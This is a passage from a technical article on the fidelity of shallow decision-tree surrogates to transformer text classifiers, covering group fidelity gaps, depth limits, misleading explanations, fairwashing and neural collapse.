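Friedman and colleagues studied simplified transformers rather than trees, but PEACH also condenses vectors using patterns in one set of documents. A feature that hardly varies among film reviews could matter a great deal for book reviews. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap in fidelity in some cases. A developer who plans to use a film-review classifier on books can measure the tree's fidelity there by running both models on unlabelled book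 reviews and comparing their predictions.

### Groups that the average hides

Fidelity can also vary within the original distribution. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of this. If $\hat F_j$ is the fidelity on group $j$ and there are $G$ groups,

$$\Delta = \max_j\left(\hat F - \hat F_j\right), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left|\hat F_j - \hat F_k\right|$$

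One measure of uneven fidelity compares the group with the lowest fidelity to the overall figure, and another averages the differences between pairs of groups. Suppose a tree matches the classifier on 96% of 800 reviews in plain English, 94% of 150 that contain slang and 70% of 50 that mix two languages. Its overall fidelity is high, at 94.4%, but fidelity on the mixed-language reviews is 24.4 points lower. The average gap between pairs of groups is 17.3 points.

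Balagopalan and colleagues tested local and global surrogates on four tabular datasets of personal data, covering income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. The same concern readily applies to text, since a tree with few splits will use them on the most common kinds of document.

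A fidelity gap between groups can also make a classifier look fairer than it is. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 30% of the comments from one group of users and 10% from everyone else, a difference of 20 points. A tree flags 20% and 10%, and its only errors are failing to flag some comments from the first group that the classifier flags. If that group writes a fifth of all comments, the tree's fidelity is 98%, but its disparity is only 10 points, half the classifier's. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the tree's disparity minus the classifier's equals the difference between the two groups' average signed errors.

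They propose reweighting or balancing the groups when fitting the surrogate. This narrowed the gaps, by an amount that depended on the dataset and the method, but did not remove them, so they recommend telling users about the remaining gaps. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same two measures. A text classifier's documents often include no information about their authors, but a developer can still compare fidelity by length, source, language or topic.

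### High fidelity with the wrong features

A tree can match the classifier on every document and still misdescribe how it works. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The classifier tests whether the second feature is at least 0, and the surrogate applies the same test to the first. Fidelity is perfect, but the surrogate leaves out the feature that the classifier uses. Embedding coordinates are rarely identical, but many are correlated closely enough for a tree to substitute one for another.

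Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender and ignored a defendant's earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The classifier was itself a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show it directly to some participants. Others saw one of three surrogates, with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%. The 41 participants, all law students, were each asked whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

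| What the participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the criminal record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the criminal record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten people, but the differences are very large, and they appeared even though the instructions warned that the explanations were not causal. No one could have detected these differences from the fidelity column.

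One response is to let people question the surrogate. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other participants an interactive version that could show, for example, how predictions varied by race, and only one of the six trusted the classifier. Another is to test causes, as Chlenski and colleagues did by deleting one sentence at a time from a question's text and comparing how two models' log-odds changed. Across their eleven models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the predictions and 0.45 for the effects of deletion, so models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences supported it. The gap narrowed among questions with the same correct answer and reversed among those both models answered correctly, so part of it comes from how the predictions cluster.

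A developer can run the same test on a surrogate tree by deleting words and checking whether the tree's probability moves with the classifier's. A PEACH tree should do fairly well, because both models receive the altered embedding from the same encoder. A good result would therefore show only that the tree responds like the classification head, not that the words in its word clouds are the ones that matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, also warns that the original model may have a mechanism that a simplified model lacks.

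The surrogate's maker may also want it to mislead. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how a company could search for a readable surrogate that is fairer than its classifier and show it to an auditor. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such surrogates also rationalise decisions about people they were not fitted to, and that they transfer to other classifiers, which makes them hard to detect. To counter this, they compute how unfair and how fair a surrogate can be while keeping high fidelity. If trees with 95% fidelity to a toxicity classifier range from no disparity between groups to a difference of 20 points, an auditor should measure disparity in the classifier's own labels rather than rely on any one tree.

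## What a depth limit costs: counting leaves and measured results

A depth limit puts a ceiling on fidelity that no amount of training data can raise. Each level can at most double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$. A leaf assigns one label, so a tree that uses all $K$ of a classifier's labels needs a depth of at least

$$d \ge \lceil \log_2 K \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two sentiment labels need one level. Five news topics need three, because two levels give only four leaves. Twenty newsgroups need five, because four levels give only 16.

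If there are more labels than leaves, the tree disagrees with the classifier on every document whose predicted label has no leaf. Let $q_{(1)} \ge q_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the shares of documents to which the classifier gives each label, from the most common label to the rarest. Then

$$F \le \sum_{k=1}^{\min(2^d,\,K)} q_{(k)}$$

When all labels are equally common, this gives the following ceilings on fidelity:

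| Labels | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 23 | 9% | 17% | 35% | 70% | 100% |

The ceiling is higher when some labels are much more common than others. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset of white wines with seven quality grades, and the four most common grades cover 96.2% of the wines. If a classifier's predictions had the same distribution, a two-level tree could in principle reach 96.2% fidelity without assigning the other three grades.

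Real trees usually fall short of these ceilings, since a label may need several leaves and the splits may not separate the labels cleanly.

### PEACH at four depth limits

Cao and colleagues tested PEACH on four datasets with depth limits of 3, 5, 10 and 15. They used the configuration that had worked best for each dataset, which meant RoBERTa embeddings for the two-label datasets and BERT embeddings for the other two. These are the accuracies on gold labels:

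| Dataset | Labels | Source classifier | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP (paraphrase pairs) | 2 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| MR (film reviews) | 2 | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.867 |
| BBCNews (news topics) | 5 | 0.969 | 0.806 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 20ng (newsgroup posts) | 20 | 0.855 | 0.492 | 0.706 | 0.841 | 0.849 |

The bounds that link accuracy to fidelity turn each score into a range of possible fidelities:

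| Dataset | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP | 0.649–0.999 | 0.648–1.000 | 0.647–0.999 | 0.658–0.990 |
| MR | 0.736–0.998 | 0.733–0.999 | 0.736–0.998 | 0.734–1.000 |
| BBCNews | 0.775–0.837 | 0.944–0.994 | 0.944–0.994 | 0.944–0.994 |
| 20ng | 0.347–0.637 | 0.561–0.851 | 0.696–0.986 | 0.704–0.994 |

Depth made almost no difference to accuracy on the two-label datasets. The best and worst depth limits differed by about 19 of the 1,725 test pairs on MSRP and 11 of the 3,554 test reviews on MR. Cao and colleagues conclude that depth has little effect on such datasets. That is a reasonable conclusion about accuracy, but the fidelity ranges are too wide to show whether the deeper trees imitated RoBERTa better.

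On BBCNews, the fidelity ranges for depths 3 and 5 do not overlap, so fidelity rose by at least 10.7 points between those limits. On 20ng, the ranges for neighbouring limits overlap, but those for depths 3 and 10 do not, so fidelity rose by at least 5.9 points between them and possibly by far more.

### The missing news topic

The three-level BBC tree labelled 169 fewer of the 1,000 test articles correctly than the five-level tree. If the five topics were equally common, each would have 200 articles, and a tree with no leaf for one topic but 97.5% accuracy otherwise would lose about 195 correct labels. The actual loss of 169 fits a missing topic with about 173 articles. Cao and colleagues describe the dataset as relatively balanced, so one topic could well be that size.

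They attribute the loss to having too few rules to cover all the classes. But a three-level tree can have eight leaves, more than enough for five topics, so the problem must be the shape of the tree. The best single tree for BBCNews has seven leaves and a depth of five, so five of its six splits are on the longest path. A greedy algorithm chooses the same splits above a depth limit as it would without one. Stopping this tree after three levels would therefore keep three of those five splits and possibly the sixth, which gives four or five leaves. Four leaves are too few for five topics, and five are enough only if each has a different label.

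A more balanced tree might have covered all five topics in three levels. The best forest on BBCNews reached 97.0% accuracy with no tree deeper than three, although voting may have made up for topics that individual trees missed. Cao and colleagues didn't report results for a depth limit of four, which would have given the lopsided tree another level to separate the last topic.

The missing-topic explanation is easy to test. Given the fidelity range, the three-level tree disagreed with BERT on between 163 and 225 articles. If BERT gave most of those articles the same label, and no leaf has that label, the explanation is right. If the disagreements are spread over several topics, the tree has a more general problem.

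### A score no single three-level tree could reach

The reported 20ng accuracy of 49.2% at depth 3 is too high for a single tree. With eight leaves, a tree can predict at most eight of the 20 newsgroups, which would contain 40% of the posts if the groups were equal in size. Apache Mahout's *Twenty Newsgroups Classification Example* lists test groups ranging from 251 posts on religion to 399 on hockey, but even eight groups the size of the hockey group would contain only 42.4% of the 7,532 test posts.

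The depth-test scores for 20ng probably come from a forest, not a single tree. The best configuration for 20ng was a forest of ten trees, which scored 84.9% in the main experiments, the same as the depth test at 15 levels. The best single tree scored 81.5%, below the depth test's 84.1% at 10 levels.

Ten trees with eight leaves each have 80 leaves in total, so each newsgroup could have a leaf in four trees on average. Suppose four trees label a hockey post correctly, and the six trees without a hockey leaf divide their votes among baseball, cars and other groups. Hockey wins with four votes, even though most of the trees are wrong.

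Another possible explanation is that the tree-growing software counts depth differently, so a limit of 3 allows four levels of splits. A single tree would then have up to 16 leaves and could reach 49.2%. That still wouldn't explain why the scores at depths 10 and 15 are higher than the best single tree's.

The two-label results probably come from forests too. The best configurations for MSRP and MR used five trees each, and every score in their rows is higher than the best single tree's (79.7% and 86.0%). All four MSRP scores are also above 81.9%, the best PEACH result on that dataset in the main experiments. A depth limit may have reduced overfitting, or the results may vary by a point or more between runs because each forest selects features at random. If the results vary that much, the small differences between depths on MSRP mean very little.

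So only the BBCNews row is likely to describe a tree that a person could read. On 20ng, a single three-level tree could be at most 42.4% accurate by the count above. Its fidelity is also limited, because BERT mislabels 14.5% of the posts and so can assign the eight covered labels to at most 42.4% + 14.5% = 56.9% of them. The tree would disagree with BERT on at least 43% of posts, and on about 58% if BERT's predictions are distributed like the gold labels. A moderator reading the tree as a summary of the classifier would learn nothing about the other twelve categories.

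### How large the trees grew without a tight limit

The best single trees from the main PEACH experiments, where the limit was 95 levels, show how much a low limit removes. In this table, "fewest possible levels" means the number of levels in a balanced tree with the same number of leaves.

| Dataset | Leaves | Training documents per leaf | Fewest possible levels | Actual depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
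| MSRP | 341 | 12 | 9 | 29 |
| SST2 | 38 | 182 | 6 | 11 |
| MR | 176 | 40 | 8 | 18 |
| IMDB | 702 | 36 | 10 | 95 |
| SICK | 244 | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| BBCNews | 7 | 175 | 3 | 5 |
| TREC | 92 | 59 | 7 | 12 |
| 20ng | 119 | 95 | 7 | 10 |
| Ohsumed | 616 | 5 | 10 | 80 |

Each leaf is one rule, so a complete explanation takes seven rules for BBCNews and 702 for IMDB, although IMDB has only two labels. The number of labels sets the minimum size of a tree but is a poor guide to its final size. The IMDB tree has 351 leaves per label, compared with six for 20ng and 1.4 for BBCNews.

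Limiting a large tree's depth doesn't necessarily reduce its accuracy much. On MSRP the best single tree has 341 leaves and an accuracy of 79.7%, while a forest of five three-level trees, with at most 40 leaves in total, scored 82.5%. Most of the 341 leaves evidently add little accuracy on new documents, unsurprisingly given that an average leaf holds only 12 training pairs. On 20ng the lower levels matter much more, since accuracy rose by 35 points between depths 3 and 10.

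All nine trees are also deeper than balanced trees with as many leaves. The IMDB tree has 95 levels, but ten would be enough for its 702 leaves. A depth limit works poorly for lopsided trees because it cuts off the longest branch while leaving room for more leaves elsewhere. For the BBC tree, a limit of seven leaves would keep every rule, but a limit of three levels loses at least two.

### Depth and fidelity in other surrogates

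Chyung and colleagues directly measured fidelity at different tree depths for an image classifier. They fitted their concept trees to the predictions of ResNet50, after retraining its final layer on photographs from eight classes, such as airplanes, cats and fruit. Fidelity rose steeply over the first few levels and flattened beyond about ten. With only four classes it flattened sooner, and a five-level tree matched 91.3% of the network's predictions, nearly as many as far deeper trees did.

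Leaf counting explains only the start of these curves, because three levels are enough to give each of the eight classes a leaf. Further levels help by giving a class several leaves, each for a different combination of concepts. Eventually the features limit fidelity. Each split in these trees tests whether a detector found a concept in the image, so two images with the same set of detected concepts reach the same leaf. If the network gives them different labels, no tree using those features can match both labels. Averaging embedding coordinates can cause the same problem, as it did for documents B and C in the hand-worked example.

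Mutahar and Miller (2022) found a similar curve in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*. Their source classifier identified bird species, and their trees split on concepts, such as a yellow body, that an algorithm had extracted from the network. They tested even-numbered depths from 2 to 24 with ten species and 15 concepts. Accuracy rose considerably up to about depth ten and then roughly levelled off.

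That plateau may partly reflect a shortage of images. The dataset has 5,994 training images of 200 species, or about 30 per species, so a tree for ten species learns from about 300. A full ten-level tree would have 1,024 leaves, more than there are images to fill them, so growth must stop well before that, whatever the depth limit.

Mutahar and Miller then set the depth limit at ten and varied the numbers of species and concepts. On average, the trees matched 78.7% of the classifier's predictions, while a linear surrogate built on the same kind of concepts matched 88.9%. The comparison favours the linear surrogate, because its weights came directly from the classifier's final layer. But the classification head of a fine-tuned transformer is usually linear too, so a tree fitted to its embeddings could have the same disadvantage. The trees did better with very few concepts. With five, the linear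 surrogate's fidelity fell to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the trees' stayed above 50%.

Trees can also do better than linear surrogates when they explain a single prediction. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) divides an image into segments, blacks out different combinations of them and records the classifier's probabilities for each altered image. It then fits a regression tree, which predicts numbers instead of labels, with each split testing whether a segment is visible. On 100 images, the weighted squared error in the probability of the most likely class was 0.0343 for LIME's linear surrogate and 0.0069 for trees that used about 56% of the maximum depth on average. The error was zero for trees with no depth limit.

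Perfect fidelity is possible here because the set of inputs is finite. An image with ten segments has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ altered versions, and a full tree of depth ten has a leaf for each. A website's future film reviews can't be listed in advance, and their embeddings can take a practically unlimited number of values. A tree deep enough to match the classifier on every training review could still disagree with it on a new one.

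Experiments by Haldar and colleagues show that the fidelity lost to a depth limit depends heavily on the source model. They compared pairs of models on 13 tabular datasets, in part by fitting a separate surrogate tree of at most six levels to each model. On the white wine data, the tree fitted to a logistic regression, which is a linear model, matched it on 90.3% of test wines. The tree fitted to a nearest-neighbour model, which labels each wine by the grades of the most similar wines, matched it on only 55.7%. Both trees had the same wines, seven grades and limit of 64 leaves, so neither the number of labels nor the data alone can explain the 35-point gap.

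Among these separately fitted trees, the highest fidelity was 99.996%, for a small neural network trained on the Adult income data. The network's accuracy was 74.5%, close to the 74.7% share of the more common label. It probably gave almost everyone that label, in which case a tree with no splits would have matched it nearly as well.

### Rare labels

When the algorithm has only a few splits, it tends to use them on the largest groups of documents. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 customer messages into 480 about billing, 480 about delivery and 40 about safety. The Gini impurity at the root is 0.538. One available split separates all the billing messages from the rest, and another does the same for the safety messages.

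| Split | Impurity after the split | Reduction | Fidelity of a one-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing against the rest | 0.074 | 0.464 | 96% |
| Safety against the rest | 0.480 | 0.058 | 52% |

CART chooses the billing split because it reduces impurity eight times as much. If the tree stops growing there, the second leaf gets the label "delivery" by majority vote, and the tree never assigns "safety". Its overall fidelity is 96%, but its fidelity on safety messages is zero. One more level could fix this if the safety messages are easy to separate from the delivery messages. With more labels, or common labels that take several splits to separate, the tree has to grow deeper before it assigns a rare label.

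Haldar and colleagues observed this effect when they trained trees to predict where two models would give different labels. In several comparisons the models disagreed on few examples, such as 6% of a set of tic-tac-toe positions and 11% of the magic dataset, and the shallowest trees found almost none of these disagreements. Where the models disagreed on more than half the examples, even shallow trees worked well.

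Fitting a separate tree to each model and comparing the two trees revealed the rare disagreements at low depth. But with deeper trees, this comparison often produced more than 1,000 rules, because each rule describes an overlap between a leaf of one tree and a leaf of the other.

### Exceptions and borderline documents

A depth limit can make a tree miss exceptions to a general pattern for the same reason it can miss rare labels. Suppose a tree splits on words, and 100 reviews contain "bad". The classifier labels 90 of them negative and the other ten positive because those ten say "not bad". If the tree stops after testing for "bad", it labels all 100 negative and disagrees with the classifier on the ten exceptions. In a tree fitted to embeddings, an exception is a small group of documents that the classifier labels differently from most others with similar feature values, and the tree may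 need several splits to isolate it.

This matters for an audit because many faults are exceptions. If a sentiment classifier wrongly labels favourable reviews negative when they mention a book, and such reviews are 2% of all reviews, a tree can reproduce none of these errors and still have 98% fidelity. A fault that affects a large share of documents, like the "Posting" header in the newsgroup example, is much more likely to influence an early split.

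A document is borderline when the classifier gives its two most likely labels nearly equal probabilities. A shallow tree can only approximate the boundary between two labels, so it often puts documents near that boundary on the wrong side. These errors are usually less serious. In Sokol and Flach's example, an image classifier assigns 49% to Labrador retriever and 48% to golden retriever. A tree that chose golden retriever would lower the fidelity score, even though the two probabilities differ by only one percentage point.

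A developer can separate these cases by listing the held-out documents on which the tree and the classifier disagree, then sorting them by the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. Documents with a small gap are borderline. For those with a large gap, the developer can first check whether any leaf in the tree predicts the classifier's label. If one does, the document may belong to an exception that the tree was too shallow to isolate, and reading a few similar documents may show what they have in common.

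## Why some tasks survive a shallow tree and others do not

A tree needs at least five levels to have a leaf for each of the 20 newsgroups. Two labels impose no such limit, but a tree with many leaves can still fail to copy a two-label classifier. Its fidelity depends on the classifier's boundary between the labels and where the documents lie around it.

With two labels, a linear head predicts the first label when $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot e > 0$. The boundary is a straight line with two features and a flat surface with more. It is usually slanted relative to the feature axes, because many features contribute to the score. A split in the tree tests only one feature, so it cuts at right angles to that feature's axis.

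### Approximating a diagonal with a staircase

Suppose there are two features, documents fill a unit square evenly, and the classifier outputs "positive" when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. The boundary is a diagonal of the square. A tree can only approximate it with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts, so the tree mislabels the triangles between the steps and the diagonal.

The best tree of depth $d$ uses its first $d-1$ levels to divide the square into $2^{d-1}$ equal columns. The last level cuts each column horizontally, halfway up the stretch where the diagonal crosses it. This gives an error of

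$$2^d \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2^{-d}\right)^2 = 2^{-(d+1)}$$

No other tree of that depth does better. Every leaf is a rectangle, and if the diagonal crosses it over a horizontal distance $\ell$, the leaf mislabels an area of at least $\ell^2/2$. These distances add up to 1 over at most $2^d$ leaves, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal.

CART doesn't find the best tree, because it is greedy. Working out its splits on the same square gives the last column of this table:

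| Depth | Most leaves | Smallest possible error | CART's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 6.25% | 8.6% |

The best three-level tree splits on $x_1$ twice before it splits on $x_2$. CART instead switches to $x_2$ after one split on $x_1$, because that gives purer groups. Two of the four nodes at the third level of its tree then have no split that would change any document's label.

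Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one feature proportional to $x_1 + x_2$, and a single split on that feature matches the classifier everywhere. The rotation changes no labels if the head's weights are rotated with the embeddings, so the tree needs a staircase of splits only because of the coordinates the transformer uses for its embeddings.

### Evidence spread over many features

The problem is worse with more than two features. Suppose $k$ independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, and the classifier outputs "positive" when their sum is above zero. Every feature contributes equally, but the best tree with one split tests only whether one feature is above zero.

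The angle between the tree's boundary and the classifier's is $\arccos(1/\sqrt{k})$. The two models disagree in the two opposite wedges between these boundaries. The normal distribution is equally dense in every direction, so the share of documents in the wedges depends only on the angle:

$$P(\text{same label}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(1/\sqrt{k})}{\pi}$$

For two features this is 75%, and for 100 it is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin.

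More levels help surprisingly little. A path of depth $d$ tests at most $d$ features. Even someone who knew the exact values of those features could do no better than to go by the sign of their sum, which matches the classifier with probability $1 - \arccos(\sqrt{d/k})/\pi$. That is a ceiling for every tree of depth $d$:

| Features | One split | Ceiling at depth 3 | Ceiling at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
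| 10 | 60.2% | 68.4% | 100% |
| 70 | 53.8% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 53.2% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

A ten-level tree can have 1,024 leaves, but with 100 such features its predictions would still differ from the classifier's on about two documents in five.

The PEACH results for film reviews rule out this extreme. On the MR dataset, Cao and colleagues used 70 features and probably a forest of five trees. With three levels each, the trees test at most 15 features per review, which would limit fidelity to 65.3% in the extreme case. The accuracies imply a fidelity of at least 73.6%, so the evidence in RoBERTa's features must be more concentrated than in the example, or the features must overlap in what they measure.

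ELMo's embeddings may be closer to the spread-out case. On the newsgroup posts, PEACH's accuracy was less than a third of the ELMo classifier's, so the classifier's head could evidently use information that the trees could not. But PEACH did better than the ELMo classifier on BBC news, so the pattern doesn't hold for every task.

### How fine-tuning can concentrate the evidence

Fine-tuning trains the transformer to separate documents with different labels. If it also draws documents with the same label together, many coordinates carry the same signal. In the limit, called neural collapse, each label's training embeddings shrink to their mean and the label means spread out evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described this in image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They also found that the head's weight vector for each label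 lines up with that label's mean, and that the classifier in effect chooses the label whose mean is nearest.

The usual measure of the shrinking compares the spread within labels, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between the label means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of labels and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which restricts the comparison to directions in which the means differ. A value of zero means complete collapse.

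A tree benefits long before that. Suppose a coordinate averages $+1$ for positive reviews and $-1$ for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A split at zero on that coordinate matches 84.1% of labels. If four coordinates carry the same signal and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a split on that average matches 97.7%. With eleven coordinates, about the number in a typical PEACH feature, the split matches more than 99.9%.

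Averaging would also have solved the example with 100 independent features if all 100 had been in one group, but correlation grouping couldn't have found that group because the features were uncorrelated. Here any two of the coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 because both follow the label. Fine-tuning that moves many coordinates together therefore also makes them easier to group.

If collapse were complete, a shallow tree could separate even many labels. All examples with the same label would share a single point, so any feature on which all the label means differ would put the labels in order. The tree could then split the list of labels in half at every level and would need only the minimum depth given by leaf counting.

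### Do fine-tuned language models collapse?

Labels move apart during fine-tuning. *DirectProbe* (2021) reports a large increase in the minimum distance between label clusters in BERT-base's last layer. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked the centres of three part-of-speech labels that started close together and found that they moved in different directions. However, a cluster can move away from its neighbours without becoming tighter, so greater distance does not imply collapse. The clusters may also be separated along a direction that does not align with any single coordinate axis.

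Rudman and colleagues' tests of individual coordinates are the best evidence that a single axis-parallel split can work. The best coordinate of fine-tuned BERT averaged 82.2% accuracy over five two-label tasks, against 83.6% for the full model. For RoBERTa the figures were 87.7% and 88.2%. BERT's two accuracies on film reviews imply that one split agreed with the full model on at least 83% of sentences. If the evidence had been spread evenly over 768 independent coordinates, one split could have agreed with the full model on about 51%. Rudman and colleagues tested no task with more than two labels, so their results provide little evidence about news topics or newsgroups.

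Direct measurements are less encouraging. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned BERT-base to detect toxic comments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. NC1 fell in the first few passes through the data, then stayed roughly level and didn't approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

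This result may not apply to the embeddings that PEACH uses. Hill and colleagues report vector lengths of 168,960 for the comments and 98,304 for the sentence pairs. These lengths are exactly 220 and 128 times 768, so the measured vectors apparently join the vectors of all the tokens in a text. The head uses only the CLS vector, which could be much more tightly clustered than the rest. Measuring NC1 on the CLS vector alone would settle the question and take far less computation.

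Theory gives some reason to expect collapse if training goes on long enough. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that the best possible solutions for very deep transformers are approximately collapsed, and more so as depth grows. Their proof assumes equally common labels and a penalty on large weights. The result describes the best solution, not the point a twelve-layer BERT reaches after four passes over the training data.

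The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, also affects neural collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*) carried out more than 3,900 training runs, mainly on small image classifiers. They didn't find full collapse with AdamW, a common choice for fine-tuning transformers. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, while the older Adam includes the shrinking in the gradient.

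For a shallow tree this failure is less serious than it sounds. In one set of runs, NC1 still fell by 97.2% with AdamW, compared with 99.5% with Adam. What failed to develop was mainly the alignment between the head's weights and the label means. A tree doesn't use the head's weights, so it needs tight clusters and can do without the alignment. Zhao and colleagues also proved, for a simplified relative of AdamW, that the squared length of the sum of the label weight vectors tends to

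$$\frac{(K-2)^2}{\lambda^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinking. Full collapse requires this sum to be zero. With two labels the formula gives zero, so this particular obstacle arises only with three or more.

In harder tasks, examples with the same label cluster less tightly relative to the separation between labels. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of within-label to between-label variance of about 0.0001 for handwritten digit images and above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection.

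The sizes of the PEACH trees suggest a similar range for text. If the training embeddings had collapsed completely, each tree would have had one leaf per label. The BBC news tree came close to this. The trees for the newsgroups and for MSRP, the paraphrase dataset, had many times more leaves than labels, even though Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the newsgroup classifier for 30 passes instead of four.

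Held-out training data may be a simpler explanation for part of the excess. Cao and colleagues held back 408 of the 4,076 MSRP training pairs during fine-tuning but seem to have used all 4,076 to grow the tree. At its test accuracy, the classifier would mislabel about 70 of the 408. If the tree learned from gold labels, it would need extra leaves to isolate those pairs, but probably not enough to account for all 341.

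Hill and colleagues cite earlier work that found collapse on the training documents but not on held-out data. A tree can therefore show perfect fidelity on the transformer's training documents but lower fidelity on new ones, whose embeddings are more scattered.

### What separation guarantees, and what it doesn't

Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) proved in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* that whether well-separated labels allow a small tree depends on the kind of separation.

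One theorem shows that, for any tree size, there is a dataset with two features that a straight line separates perfectly but on which every tree of that size does hardly better than chance. The dataset consists of groups of four points along a descending diagonal. Each group surrounds a point $(i, -i)$, with positive points at $(i, -i+\varepsilon)$ and $(i+\varepsilon, -i)$ and negative points at $(i, -i-\varepsilon)$ and $(i-\varepsilon, -i)$.

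The two coordinates sum to $\varepsilon$ for every positive point and $-\varepsilon$ for every negative one, so the sum separates the classes. But a threshold on one coordinate only cuts the row of groups in two, and apart from a few points next to the cut, each side has equal numbers of positives and negatives. A leaf therefore labels correctly at most half its points, plus four. With 81 groups, or 324 points, a tree with eight leaves labels at most $162 + 32 = 194$ correctly, which is just under 60%.

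This is the staircase problem with every document close to the diagonal. The construction needs either an unlimited range of feature values or, after rescaling, a gap between the labels that shrinks towards zero. Fine-tuned embeddings should look quite different, since training moves most documents away from the boundary. But the theorem does show that a linear head alone does not guarantee that a shallow tree can reproduce the classifier's predictions.

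Moshkovitz and colleagues next assumed that every feature lies between −1 and 1 and that the data is $r$-separated. This means that any two examples with different labels differ by at least $2r$ on some feature. A tree of depth at most

$$\frac{6d}{r}$$

then labels every training example correctly, where $d$ is now the number of features. The proof places a grid of evenly spaced thresholds on each feature. The spacing is less than $2r$, so at least one threshold lies between any two examples with different labels, and a tree that runs through all the tests separates them all.

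The upper bound on depth doesn't depend on the number of training documents, but with 70 features and $r = 0.5$ it is still 840 levels. A shallow tree remains possible, though the bound gives a developer no reason to expect one.

Separation of this kind cannot guarantee a much smaller tree. Moshkovitz and colleagues show this with parity, where every feature is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The four reviews that combined "not" with "good" or "bad" are the two-feature case. Until a path has tested every feature, exactly half of the examples left on it are positive. With $d$ features, a tree needs at least $\gamma 2^d$ nodes to reach an accuracy of $0.5 + \gamma$. For 20 features, 60% accuracy takes more than 100,000 nodes.

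A linear head cannot compute parity from the embedding coordinates, because no straight boundary separates odd from even. A tree that imitates the head on those coordinates therefore never has to reproduce parity.

The most useful result combines a straight boundary with a margin. Scale the boundary's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, and let $y$ be 1 for positive documents and −1 for negative ones. The margin is $\gamma$ if

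$$y\,(w\cdot x) \ge \gamma$$

for every document $x$. Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that some single split then has an accuracy of at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}$, or as close to it as desired.

When all features are −1 or 1, we can flip their signs where necessary so that all the weights are positive. For each document, the features that point to the correct label must then have a total weight of at least $(1+\gamma)/2$, or the weighted sum would be below $\gamma$. The weighted average accuracy of the features is therefore at least $(1+\gamma)/2$, so at least one feature must be at least that accurate.

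The theorem holds for any weighting of the documents, so it also holds at every node of a growing tree. With a margin, some split always has positive information gain, so a greedy algorithm never gets stuck as it did with "not" and "bad".

If the margin has its maximum value of 1, every feature with nonzero weight must equal the label exactly, as it could after complete collapse, and one split is enough. In the earlier example with independent normal features, documents lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so there is no margin.

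From the margin theorem and earlier work on CART, Moshkovitz and colleagues derive a tree size of $1/\varepsilon^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$ and a margin of $\gamma$, regardless of the number of features. In practice this is far too pessimistic. On a mushroom dataset with 113 yes-or-no features, they measured a margin of 0.02, which makes $1/\gamma^2$ equal to 2,500. Yet ordinary decision trees classified the test mushrooms almost perfectly with about eleven splits.

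### When a fixed depth is enough

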